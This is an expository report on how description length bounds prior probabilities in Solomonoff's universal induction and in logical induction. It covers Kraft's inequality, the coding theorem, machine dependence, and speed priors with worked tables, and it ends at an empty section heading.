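# Description complexity as a limit on prior probabilities in universal and logical induction

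## Programs, description lengths and sentences that cannot be proved

A prior probability is the weight that a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before seeing any evidence. Bayes' rule determines how the weights change with evidence, but not what they should be at the start. Universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, sets the starting weights by giving more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can describe. Logical induction, a much newer theory, assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Description length also bounds these probabilities, but in the opposite direction. Both theories need an exact definition of a shortest description, and some facts about what a computer can and cannot determine about it.

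### Programs that mark their own end

A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, is a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine takes a coded description of any other Turing machine, followed by an input for that machine, and produces the output that the other machine would have produced, much as an ordinary computer does when it runs an interpreter for a programming language. For a fixed universal machine U, a program is a string of bits, and a description of an object x (a string, a number, a sentence) is a program that makes U print x and stop. The description complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest such program. Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s, and most of the literature calls it Kolmogorov complexity.

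The definition requires that no program for U be the beginning of another, which makes the set of programs prefix-free. The set {0, 10, 110, 111} is prefix-free, but {0, 01} is not, because 01 begins with 0. In *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, Gács (2021) describes such a machine as one that reads its input bit by bit, with no end-marker, so the bits themselves must show where the program stops. This makes programs longer. To mark the end of an n-bit string, a program can put a 0 after every bit except the last and a 1 after the last, which doubles the length. Or it can give the number n in this doubled form and then the string itself, for about n + 2 log n bits (logarithms here are to base 2). In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin works out both methods for a universal machine based on the programming language LISP, with totals of 2n + 140 bits for the first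 and n + K(n) + 441 bits for the second.

"Print 0 a million times" completely describes a string of a million zeros. The only part of the program that grows with the length of the string is the number, which has 20 binary digits, or 40 in doubled form, so a few hundred bits should be enough on a machine like Chaitin's. By contrast, "a million tosses of a fair coin" does not identify a particular record of tosses, because it fits 2^1,000,000 different ones. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, make the same point with a thousand nines and a random thousand-digit number. Chaitin's second method gives an upper limit of 1,000,621 bits for the coin record: a million for the tosses, at most 180 for their number and 441 for overhead.

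Almost no record of n tosses has a program much shorter than n bits. There are 2^n such records but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one record in 2^k has a program that short. For k = 20, this is fewer than one record in a million. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) give this counting argument in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*

### Kraft's inequality

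Programs are required to be prefix-free because of Kraft's inequality, a result from coding theory. Under this inequality, if a set of strings is prefix-free and each string p of length |p| gets the weight 2^(−|p|), then the weights add up to at most 1.

In the proof, each string p corresponds to the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with p. These numbers form an interval of length 2^(−|p|). For example, 0 corresponds to the left half, 10 to the next quarter, and 110 to the next eighth. If neither of two strings begins with the other, their intervals do not overlap. Non-overlapping intervals between 0 and 1 have a total length of at most 1.

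The shortest programs for the objects x, one chosen for each, form a prefix-free set, so the weights 2^(−K(x)) sum to at most 1. If the programs didn't have to be prefix-free, the sum could be infinite, because there are 2^n strings of length n, each with weight 2^(−n), so each length could contribute 1. The sum is in fact less than 1. If U reads its bits from coin tosses, 2^(−|p|) is the probability that the tosses spell out p, and some of the probability goes to tosses on which U runs forever and some to longer programs for x. An assignment like this, which resembles a probability distribution except that its total may be less than 1, is called a semimeasure.

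The converse of the inequality also holds. For any list of lengths whose weights add up to at most 1, we can build a prefix-free code with exactly those lengths by cutting intervals of the matching sizes from the left end of the line, largest first, and reading off a string from each.

### Changing the machine

K depends on the choice of U, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For every other self-delimiting machine F, there is a constant c_F such that, for every x, K(x) on U is at most K(x) on F plus c_F. This is because U can run F's shortest program for x when that program is preceded by a fixed string that makes U simulate F. The length of that string is c_F. If F is also universal, a similar bound holds in the other direction, so the complexities on the two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, called the invariance constant.

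The machine U must be able to run any other machine's programs with only a fixed addition to their length. Universality alone does not guarantee this. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a universal machine that accepts programs only as strings of ones, where the number of ones encodes the program. This machine can simulate every other machine, but its descriptions are exponentially longer.

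The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter for one machine written for the other. In a passage quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, Kolmogorov guessed in 1965 that reasonable machines would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. His example of an object with a practically definite complexity was the text of *War and Peace*. A few hundred bits are negligible for a novel, but a mathematical sentence of forty symbols, at eight bits a symbol, takes only 320 bits to write out in full, so the constant can be as large as the sentence's complexity. A difference of 300 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^300, or about 10^90. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the dependence on the machine "a fundamental problem" for short sequences, and *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that in practice the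 constant can be arbitrarily large.

Any string, however irregular, has complexity 1 on a universal machine with that string built into its hardware. Rathmanner and Hutter treat such machines as a philosophical nuisance and exclude them by assuming that any two natural machines have short interpreters for each other. They concede that picking the most natural machine as the standard for the others is circular. Kraft's inequality still limits the effect of choosing an unusual machine, because at most 2^k objects can have complexity k or less on any machine. A machine can make a few chosen objects look simple, but this leaves less weight for the rest. K therefore provides very little information about which of two short sentences is simpler. It is much more informative about how complexity grows along an infinite family of sentences, because K increases while the constant that depends on the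 choice of machine stays fixed.

### Approximation from above

No program computes K. The proof formalizes Berry's paradox about "the smallest integer not definable in less than eleven words", a phrase of ten words. If some program did compute K, we could use it to build another program that goes through all strings in order until it finds one with complexity above n, then prints that string. The new program consists of a fixed part and the number n, so its length is a constant plus about log n + 2 log log n. For large n this is less than n, so the program would print a string that no program of n bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff use the same argument to prove the stronger result that, on any infinite computable set of strings, a computable lower bound on K never rises above some fixed number.

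Upper estimates of K(x), however, can be computed by running all programs of up to t bits for t steps each, noting the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far, then raising t and repeating. The estimate never increases, and it eventually reaches K(x). But the procedure doesn't show when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running may later print x or may never stop. Similarly, someone who compresses a file has a description of it but no general way to rule out a shorter one.

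As the estimate of K(x) falls, the estimate of 2^(−K(x)) rises. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below in this way, even if the error at each step cannot be computed. So the weights 2^(−K(x)) form a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Every computable probability distribution is also lower semicomputable.

### The upper bound on computable priors

Description length limits priors in the following sense. Let P be a lower semicomputable prior over a countable set of distinct items, with weights that add up to at most 1. Then there is a constant c, depending on P, such that for every item x

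P(x) ≤ c · 2^(−K(x)).

When a program can compute P outright, each x can be given a codeword of about −log P(x) bits, because the converse of Kraft's inequality guarantees a prefix-free code with these lengths. A machine can decode this code, so by the invariance theorem K(x) exceeds −log P(x) by at most a constant. Rearranging gives the bound P(x) ≤ c·2^(−K(x)) for some constant c.

If P is only lower semicomputable, its final values are not available when the intervals are cut. The proof of the coding theorem that Gács sets out therefore cuts them while the approximation to P is still rising. Whenever the approximation first shows that P(x) is greater than 2^(−k), for some item x and whole number k, the procedure reserves the next free interval of length 2^(−k−1) for x. The powers 2^(−k) below P(x) add up to less than 2P(x), so the intervals for x, each half as long, take up less than P(x),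 and the intervals for all items fit between 0 and 1. Each interval contains the interval of some bit string that is at least a quarter as long, and that string serves as a program for x. The longest interval reserved for x has length at least P(x)/4, so x has a program of at most −log P(x) + 4 bits. Simulating the decoder on U adds a constant, and the bound follows as before.

One prior dominates another if it is everywhere at least some fixed positive multiple of the other. There is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, m, that dominates all the others. The coding theorem states that K(x) equals −log m(x) up to a constant, so 2^(−K) also dominates them all. Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, attributes the theorem to Leonid Levin and, independently, to Chaitin. He adds that the equality fails for the beginnings of infinite sequences, the case that Solomonoff's universal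 mixture covers, and that a slightly weaker bound holds there.

Grünwald and Vitányi remark in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that the lower semicomputable distributions, to which the bound applies, include every named distribution with computable parameters. The largest of these distributions is not computable, because no computable distribution dominates all the other computable ones, as Gács notes in *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy*.

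The strength of the bound depends on c, which for a computable P is about 2^(K(P)), where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes P. A prior can put half its weight on one particular record of a million coin tosses, even if the record has complexity of about a million. Any program for that prior has to contain the record, so c is of the order of 2^1,000,000 and the inequality still holds. The bound therefore doesn't limit the weight of any single item until the prior is fixed. If a program of 1,000 bits computes P, then a million-toss record that no program shortens appreciably gets a weight of at most about 2^(−999,000).

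There is no matching lower bound. P may give an item x a probability far below 2^(−K(x)), or even zero, but a draw from P is unlikely to produce such an item. The probability of drawing an x with P(x) below 2^(−k) · 2^(−K(x)) is less than 2^(−k).

The argument also relies on the items sharing a total weight of 1. Mathematical sentences don't have to share a total in this way. The sentences 0 = 0, 1 = 1, 2 = 2 and so on can all have probability 1, although their complexities grow without limit. An upper bound in terms of K therefore does not carry over to the probabilities of sentences. Logical inductors, which put prices on sentences, satisfy a lower bound instead. If the axioms do not refute a sentence, its price stays above a constant times 2 to the power of minus its complexity.

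### Theories, models and independence

A theory, written Γ, is a set of axioms in a formal language. This report considers only theories whose axioms a program can list. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic, and a theorem is the last sentence of a proof. A theory refutes a sentence if it proves the sentence's negation. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is one such theory. Another is Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), which can express practically all of mathematics.

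A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. The rules of logic preserve truth, so every theorem is true in every model of the theory. Kurt Gödel proved the converse, that a sentence true in every model has a proof, for first-order logic, which is the usual setting of PA and ZFC.

Models can show that a statement can be neither proved nor refuted from a set of axioms. Euclid's parallel postulate is an example. In its modern form, it states that through a point not on a given line there is exactly one line that never meets the given one. Geometers tried for about two thousand years to derive it from Euclid's other axioms. The ordinary plane is a model in which all the axioms hold, including the postulate, so the postulate cannot be refuted from the others. For a second model, take only the points inside a circle, let "line" mean a chord of the circle, and redefine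 distance so that every chord is infinitely long. The other axioms still hold, but infinitely many chords through a point off a given chord never meet it. The postulate is false in this model, so it cannot be proved from the other axioms.

A sentence that a theory neither proves nor refutes is independent of that theory. Independence is relative to the axioms. The parallel postulate, for example, is independent of Euclid's other axioms but trivially provable once it is added to them. Rathmanner and Hutter, comparing induction with deduction, match probability 0 with falsity, probability 1 with truth, and the values in between with sentences "true in some models but false in others".

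Description complexity also supplies independent sentences. Suppose that everything a theory such as PA proves about whole numbers is true. A program can list the theory's theorems until it finds one of the form "K(x) is greater than m", and then print that x. For large m the program is far shorter than m bits, so any such theorem it found would be false. The theory therefore proves no such sentence once m passes a threshold, which Gács puts at little more than the length of the program that lists the axioms, plus a constant. If the threshold is 10,000 bits, then for nearly every record of a million coin tosses, the sentence "the complexity of this record is greater than 10,000" is true, so the theory can't refute it, but can't prove it either.

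Such a sentence differs from the parallel postulate in that it has a definite truth value in a favoured model, the ordinary whole numbers. Any model of PA in which it is false must contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. Geometry has no such favoured model, since the plane and the disc of chords both satisfy Euclid's remaining axioms.

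## Predicting a sequence of bits with weights set by program length

Suppose a source produces bits one at a time, and before each bit a forecaster states the probability that it will be a 1. The source may be a coin, a fixed rule such as one that computes the binary digits of π, or a mixture of rule and chance. In 1964 Solomonoff proposed averaging the forecasts of all the hypotheses that programs can describe, giving less weight to those with longer programs. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this setting is general, because any problem of inductive inference amounts to predicting how some sequence continues.

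A hypothesis ν assigns to each finite string x the probability ν(x) that the source's output begins with x. A fair coin, for example, gives every string of n bits the probability 2^(−n). After x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is ν(x1)/ν(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. For an ordinary probability distribution, ν(x0) and ν(x1) add up to ν(x), but for a semimeasure on sequences they may add up to less, because the source may print x and then nothing more.

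### Solomonoff's mixture and its repair

The obvious hypotheses to average are the computable probability distributions. There are countably many of them, so they can all have positive weights that sum to at most 1. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Solomonoff described this weighted average in his 1964 paper and remarked that no program computes it.

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly computing its forecast for the next bit and adding a bit to which it gives probability 1/2 or less. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the true next bit a probability above 1/2. A predictor that learned the sequence would eventually give the true bits probabilities close to 1. It also follows that no program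 can list all the computable distributions and nothing else, because a weighted sum over such a list would be a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence.

In 1970 Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin put the proposal on a rigorous footing by widening the class to all lower semicomputable semimeasures. A program can list these. It goes through all programs that print rising estimates of ν(x) for every x, and holds back any part of an estimate that would make ν(x0) + ν(x1) greater than ν(x) or the total greater than 1. Each program on the list then approximates some semimeasure from below, and every lower semicomputable semimeasure appears somewhere. The universal mixture is the weighted sum

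M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x),

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that prints ν's place on the list. By Kraft's inequality the weights add up to at most 1. A program can approximate both the weights and the values ν(x) from below, so M is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure and belongs to the class over which it averages.

Even with this repair, the forecasts themselves are not semicomputable. A forecast is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and as the estimates of both terms rise, their ratio can move up or down. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program approximates the forecasts from below. If one did, we could print 1s until the approximation showed a forecast for 1 above 1/2, which must happen because M's forecasts converge on the sequence of all 1s. Then we could print a 0 and repeat the process forever. The resulting sequence is computable, yet M would infinitely often give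 the actual next bit a probability below 1/2, which contradicts its convergence on computable sequences. A program can approach M's forecasts in the limit, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Sterkenburg asks what is gained by using the wider class, since anyone who accepts an uncomputable predictor could have kept the simpler mixture over computable distributions.

### Coin tosses as programs

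M has an equivalent form that does not use hypotheses. A monotone machine reads its input and writes its output one bit at a time, and never erases output. If the input to a universal monotone machine U is a sequence of fair coin tosses, the probability that its output begins with x is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all strings p that make U print an output beginning with x and have no shorter prefix that does so.

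This sum is a mixture because the universal machine U first reads a self-delimiting code for another monotone machine, then runs that machine on the remaining coin tosses. A given k-bit code comes up with probability 2^(−k). Each monotone machine, fed with coin tosses, generates a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every such semimeasure comes from some machine. The output of U is therefore an average over all these semimeasures, weighted according to the lengths of the machines' codes. For a given U, the two forms of M can differ by a bounded factor. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, cites a theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter that the two definitions yield the same class of semimeasures when U ranges over all universal machines and the weights over all permitted weightings.

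Some tosses make U print x and then run forever without printing anything else, so M(x) is greater than M(x0) + M(x1). *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes two ways of treating the difference. One can rescale the forecasts at each step so that they add up to 1, or interpret the difference as the probability that the sequence ends at x.

### Domination and the loss bounds

Every term in the sum that defines M is zero or positive, so M(x) is at least as large as any one term:

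M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

Thus M dominates every ν in the class. To turn this into a statement about prediction, measure a forecast by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is 0 for a correct forecast made with certainty, 1 bit for an even chance and 10 bits for a probability of 1/1024. The probability of a string is the product of the forecasts for its successive bits, so the total loss of ν on x is −log ν(x). Taking logarithms in the inequality gives

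−log M(x) ≤ −log ν(x) + K(ν).

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of a hypothesis with weight 2^(−k) by at most k bits, however long the sequence. The bound holds for every sequence, whatever its source. If ν is a deterministic rule that fits the sequence, its loss is zero, so M's total loss is at most K(ν). M loses at least 1 bit each time it assigns the true bit a probability of 1/2 or less. For a rule with a 1,000-bit program, this can happen at most 1,000 times, although the bound doesn't show when.

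For a source that involves chance, described by a computable distribution μ, the natural comparison is between M's forecast and the true probability. Averaged over the sequences that μ produces, M's extra loss at one step is the relative entropy between the two forecasts. Pinsker's inequality makes this at least 2/ln 2 times the squared difference between the two probabilities of a 1. Adding up all the steps gives the bound on total squared error:

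Σ E[(M's forecast − μ's forecast)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

The constant ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most 347, so an error of 0.1 could occur fewer than 35,000 times. A finite total also means the errors shrink to zero with probability 1.

### Three hypotheses on the sequence 010101...

A mixture of three hypotheses with made-up program lengths shows how the weights change. A 2-bit program describes a fair coin. A 5-bit program alternates 0 and 1 forever. A 10-bit program alternates for six bits and then prints only 1s. Their starting weights are 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1024, and the table gives each one's share of the total weight as the bits arrive.

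| Bits seen | Coin (2 bits) | Alternation (5 bits) | Alternation, then 1s (10 bits) | Mixture's forecast for the true next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.6% | 11.1% | 0.3% | 55.7% |
| 0 | 79.5% | 19.9% | 0.6% | 60.2% |
| 01 | 66.0% | 33.0% | 1.0% | 67.0% |
| 010 | 49.2% | 49.2% | 1.5% | 75.4% |
| 0101 | 32.7% | 65.3% | 2.0% | 83.7% |
| 01010 | 19.5% | 78.0% | 2.4% | 90.2% |
| 010101 | 10.8% | 86.5% | 2.7% | 91.9% |
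| 0101010 | 5.9% | 94.1% | 0 | 97.1% |
| 01010101 | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0 | 98.5% |

Each new bit halves the coin's weight and leaves the weight of a correct deterministic rule unchanged. The alternating rule's program is 3 bits longer than the coin's, so the rule starts with one eighth of the coin's weight and equals it after three observations. Both deterministic rules predict the first six bits correctly, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial 32 to 1 until the seventh bit, where their predictions differ.

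The mixture's total loss over the infinite sequence approaches 3.17 bits, below the bound of 5. The loss is lower because the three weights add up to only 289/1024, so the alternating rule starts with 11 percent of the total weight rather than 1/32.

### What the program lengths contribute

If the alternating rule had needed 50 bits, its weight would have matched the coin's after 48 observations instead of three, and the mixture would still have learned the sequence. Convergence doesn't depend on program length. The derivation above holds for any positive weights w(ν) that sum to at most 1, with −log w(ν) in place of K(ν). Sterkenburg states the bound in this general form and derives convergence for every distribution in a countable class from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins.

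Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, consider an urn of dice that show a six with different frequencies. Someone draws a die and throws it repeatedly to identify its kind. The answer may depend heavily on the prior probabilities of the different kinds after a few throws, but the probability of the true kind approaches 1 as the number of throws grows, whatever the priors were, as long as none was zero.

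Program length determines how good a guarantee can be across the whole list of hypotheses. By the coding theorem, any lower semicomputable weights satisfy w(ν) ≤ c · 2^(−K(ν)) for some constant c, so the guarantee −log w(ν) can be at most log c bits smaller than K(ν). Many weightings do far worse than K(ν). For example, suppose the nth hypothesis on the list has weight 1/(n(n+1)). These weights add up to 1 and guarantee an extra loss of at most about 2 log n bits. For the hypothesis in place 2^1000, this bound is about 2,000 bits, although K(ν) is small because a very short program can print the number 2^1000.

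The weights must approach zero along any infinite list of hypotheses, because at most 2^k hypotheses can have a weight of 2^(−k) or more. This bound doesn't determine which hypotheses should come early in the list.

The bound on squared error also assumes that some program describes the source. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians are. If no program describes the source, M still predicts nearly as well as any hypothesis that a program does describe, but all of them may predict badly.

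### Whether the mixture justifies Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Advocates of universal induction often present M as its mathematical form, tempered by the ancient philosopher Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that agrees with the observations. Rathmanner and Hutter go further and write that Solomonoff's work arguably solves the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference, and *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* claims that compressing descriptions almost always gives optimal prediction.

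In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) reconstructs the argument behind such claims as follows. M gives more probability to continuations with shorter descriptions, which amounts to a preference for simplicity. M also converges to the truth for every computable source. Therefore, a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

Sterkenburg objects that the conclusion only restates an assumption made at the start. The theorem equating the two forms of M shows that the predictors that run on random programs are the same as the Bayesian mixtures over lower semicomputable semimeasures. A Bayesian mixture converges whenever the true source is among its hypotheses. The proof therefore assumes that the source is of a kind that programs can describe and concludes, without appealing to simplicity, that M is reliable for such sources. Sterkenburg adds in his 2026 chapter that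 the coin in the random-program form need not be fair. With suitable universal machines, a coin that lands 1 two-thirds of the time generates the same class of mixtures, even though two programs of equal length can then have very different probabilities.

A defender of M can reply that convergence is too weak a standard, because it permits any finite number of errors. The size of the loss bound does depend on the weights, and weights of 2^(−K(ν)) give the best bound up to a constant. This gives M a real advantage when the source has a short program, because a preference for short programs then soon improves its predictions, but the mathematics does not imply that actual sources have short programs. If the shortest program for the source has a billion bits, the bound allows a billion bits of extra loss, and a prior that happened to favour that source would do much better.

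Sterkenburg also questions whether a computable approximation to M inherits any distinctive preference for simplicity. By the converse of Kraft's inequality, every probability distribution corresponds to some code in which more likely strings have shorter codewords, so every predictor favours simplicity according to some code. The claim that M favours it more objectively relies on the universal machine, of which there are infinitely many.

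### The choice of machine

Neth points out that M is not guaranteed to predict another 0 after a long run of 0s, though most people would. On an ordinary machine, the program for endless 0s is shorter than the program for ten 0s followed by 1s, but on some other universal machine the order is reversed. He compares this with Nelson Goodman's riddle about the word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed, so all the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue.

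The three-hypothesis example can be spoiled in the same way. Let V be a machine that prints 010101 followed by endless 1s if its input begins with a 1, and runs the ordinary machine U on the rest of its input if that input begins with a thousand 0s. V is universal, since it can imitate any machine that U can. But U's programs are all a thousand bits longer on V, while the rule that switches to 1s takes a single bit. After 010101, V's mixture therefore gives a probability of almost 1 to the next bit being a 1. If the next bit is a 0, the mixture incurs a log loss of about a thousand bits in that step, and from then on its forecasts are exactly those of U. If V instead copied the remaining tosses to its output after reading an initial 1, the fair coin would have half of the initial weight, and the forecasts for an alternating sequence would stay close to 1/2 for about a thousand bits.

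Young cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that a sufficiently poor universal machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large. In *The Relativity of Induction*, Muhlstein (2020) proves that a suitable description language can put any finite set of hypotheses in any order and can outweigh any finite amount of data. These results depend on choosing the machine after the hypotheses or the data. If the machine is fixed first, enough data will overcome its constants. Requiring this order prevents anyone from tailoring the machine to a known result, but it gives no reason to choose one machine over another.

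Markus Müller looked for such a reason in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), using a random process in which universal machines simulate one another. The idea was that contrived machines should be hard to simulate and so should turn up rarely. Each machine's long-run frequency would then have given it a weight independent of any starting choice, but Müller proved that no stable frequencies exist for the set of all machines. Muhlstein gives a more elementary argument against a privileged language. When complexity is measured in a given language, that language is always the simplest, because it is the only one that needs no interpreter.

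Averaging over all the machines also leaves a choice to make, that of the weights. Young studies such a mixture and proves that it is always another Solomonoff mixture, for some universal machine. The average does help with Young's purpose, which is to learn from a collection of separate sequences. Each sequence shifts weight towards the machines that predicted it well, and the average error beyond that of the true generator tends to zero as the collection grows. The initial weights still determine the size of the total error.

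Two replies from 2026 accept that no machine is privileged. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one reference machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people can coordinate on because it stands out. Each reasoner's programming language and background information go into an oracle, an additional sequence of bits that the machine can consult, and the bounds explicitly account for the oracle's influence. The constants of the agreed reference machine stay small. But a reasoner could put an interpreter for V into the oracle, so the bounds still depend on the reasoner's choice of machine, though the dependence is easier to see in the oracle.

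*Realism about the external world* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting only predictions that hold for every universal machine. One such prediction is that after n 1s and no 0s, the probability of another 1 tends to 1 as n grows. This standard removes the arbitrariness of choosing a machine, but it also rules out nearly all forecasts from a fixed amount of data, because after ten 1s, or even a million, there is some universal machine for which 0 is the more likely next bit.

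### Neth's dilemma for computable approximations

The usual defence against machine dependence is that the disagreements disappear in the long run. Any two universal mixtures dominate each other, so they assign probability zero to the same events. Once they are rescaled to ordinary probabilities, the Blackwell-Dubins theorem therefore applies. With probability 1 according to either mixture, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event tends to zero as both are conditioned on more of the same data. On some sequences two mixtures never converge, but each mixture gives the set of these sequences probability zero.

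A separate objection is that nobody can compute M, and the usual defence is that computable approximations are good enough. Neth shows that the two defences conflict. By Putnam's construction, every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence, but a different approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. For instance, the fair-coin distribution gives probability zero to an endless run of 0s, while another computable distribution can give it probability 1.

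Two such approximations no longer assign probability zero to the same events, so the convergence theorem does not apply. Neth draws on a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If p assigns positive probability to some event to which the other distribution assigns zero, then p also assigns positive probability to polarization, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement. One could admit only approximations that assign probability zero to the same events, but then all of them would rule out some of the same computable sequences, and M was supposed to learn every computable sequence.

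Neth's argument shows only that agreement is not guaranteed, not that any two reasonable approximations will diverge. A defender might also propose increasing the computing time as the data arrive, so that the approximation keeps improving. Sterkenburg's chapter contains an answer to this. If a program decides when to stop computing and issue each forecast, the whole procedure is a single computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If no program makes that decision, nobody can carry out the method.

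He is also unconvinced by Solomonoff's suggestion that M can serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M for some universal machine and some limit on computation, so the advice to approximate M rules out no computable predictor until someone specifies the machine and the limit. The loss bound still holds in a computable setting, where a computable mixture over a computable list of distributions loses at most k bits more than any distribution on the list with weight 2^(−k). The remaining question is how many hypotheses such a list can include for a given amount of computing time.

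## Mixtures that count running time as well as length

Putnam's 1963 argument applies to every mixture that a program can compute, and Laplace's rule of succession provides a simple example. After n bits, k of which are 1s, the rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is a 1. The argument constructs a sequence that always continues with the bit the rule considers less likely, or with a 1 when both are equally likely.

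The first forecast is 1/2, so the sequence begins with a 1. The rule then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the next bit is a 0, which brings the forecast back to 1/2. The result is 101010..., which most people could continue after a few bits, yet the rule never gives the true next bit a probability above 1/2. A mixture with half its weight on 101010... and half on Laplace's rule soon learns this sequence, but the same construction can be run against the mixture. The new sequence begins with a 0, which eliminates the alternating hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule. It then continues 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the rule again never gives the true next bit a probability above 1/2.

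The construction runs the predictor once for each bit. If a forecast after n bits takes n² steps, computing the first n bits of the sequence takes about n³ steps. A predictor that learns every sequence computable within some time limit must therefore spend more than roughly that limit on its forecasts in total.

Li and Vitanyi describe several standard methods of statistics and machine learning as computable approximations to Solomonoff's prior. Many such methods restrict the set of hypotheses. Another option is to keep every program but give it less prior weight the longer it takes to run.

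### Levin's exchange rate between length and time

The simplest charge is a deadline. The complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t usually depends on the length of x. Levin's measure, which has the confusingly similar name Kt, has no deadline. It adds the logarithm of the running time to the length:

Kt(x) = min over programs p that print x of |p| + log t(p, x),

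where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. One bit of length thus trades against a doubling of the running time. A 100-bit program that needs 2^40 steps costs 140, so a 120-bit program that prints the same string in 2^10 steps, at a cost of 130, beats it.

Counting running time makes little difference for most strings. A typical record of a million coin tosses needs a description of about a million bits, and even a billion steps of copying would add only 30 bits to that. Running time matters more for strings with short descriptions that take many steps to run, such as the result of a long calculation.

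Unlike K, Kt is computable. A program that copies x gives an upper limit on Kt(x), and any program that gives a lower value must finish within a known number of steps, so a search can try them all. The Berry argument, which shows that no program computes K, does not apply to Kt. A short program could look for the first string with Kt above n, but the search would take at least about 2^n steps. The logarithm of that time is already n, so adding the program's length gives a total above n, and there is no contradiction.

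The search proceeds in phases. Phase i runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. A program p that needs t steps first finishes in phase ⌈|p| + log t⌉, so x first appears in phase ⌈Kt(x)⌉.

### The speed prior, phase by phase

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this search into a prior. Each program p that prints x during phase i adds 2^(−i) · 2^(−|p|) to the weight of x. The speed prior is the sum of these terms over all phases and programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) write it as S_Fast in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*.

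A toy machine has three programs, 0, 10 and 110, which all print strings that begin with 0101. They need 256, 32 and 8 steps respectively to print those four bits. The table shows how many steps each program receives in each phase.

| Phase | Program 0 | Program 10 | Program 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 32 | 16 | 8 (finishes) |
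| 7 | 64 | 32 (finishes) | 16 |
| 8 | 128 | 64 | 32 |
| 9 | 256 (finishes) | 128 | 64 |

Program 110 finishes in phase 6 and in every later phase, so it contributes (1/64 + 1/128 + ...) · 1/8, or 1/256. Program 10 starts contributing one phase later, but its length factor is 1/4, so it also contributes 1/256. Program 0 contributes only 1/512, although it is the shortest and would have the largest share in a mixture that ignores time.

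Length counts twice in this prior, first by delaying the phase in which a program finishes and then through the factor 2^(−|p|). Filan and colleagues prove that S_Fast(x) equals the sum of 2^(−2|p|)/t(p, x), up to a constant factor. They propose a variant, S_Kt, that counts length once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

| Program | Steps | Share if only length counts | Share under S_Fast | Share under S_Kt |
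|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 57.1% | 20% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 32 | 28.6% | 40% | 30.8% |
| 110 | 8 | 14.3% | 40% | 61.5% |

Both priors favour sources that run fast. Under S_Kt, the strings that no program prints within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. Slow explanations also lose influence as the data grow. If a program p of length |p| prints the first n bits in f(n) steps, all the programs that need more than g(n) steps have a combined weight of at most 2^|p| · f(n)/g(n) times the weight of p. This bound tends to zero whenever g grows faster than f, but it can take very long to become small. With a 1,000-bit program, f(n) = n and g(n) = n², the bound is 2^1000/n, which is useless for any sequence that anyone could observe.

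### What the time charge costs in prediction and in computation

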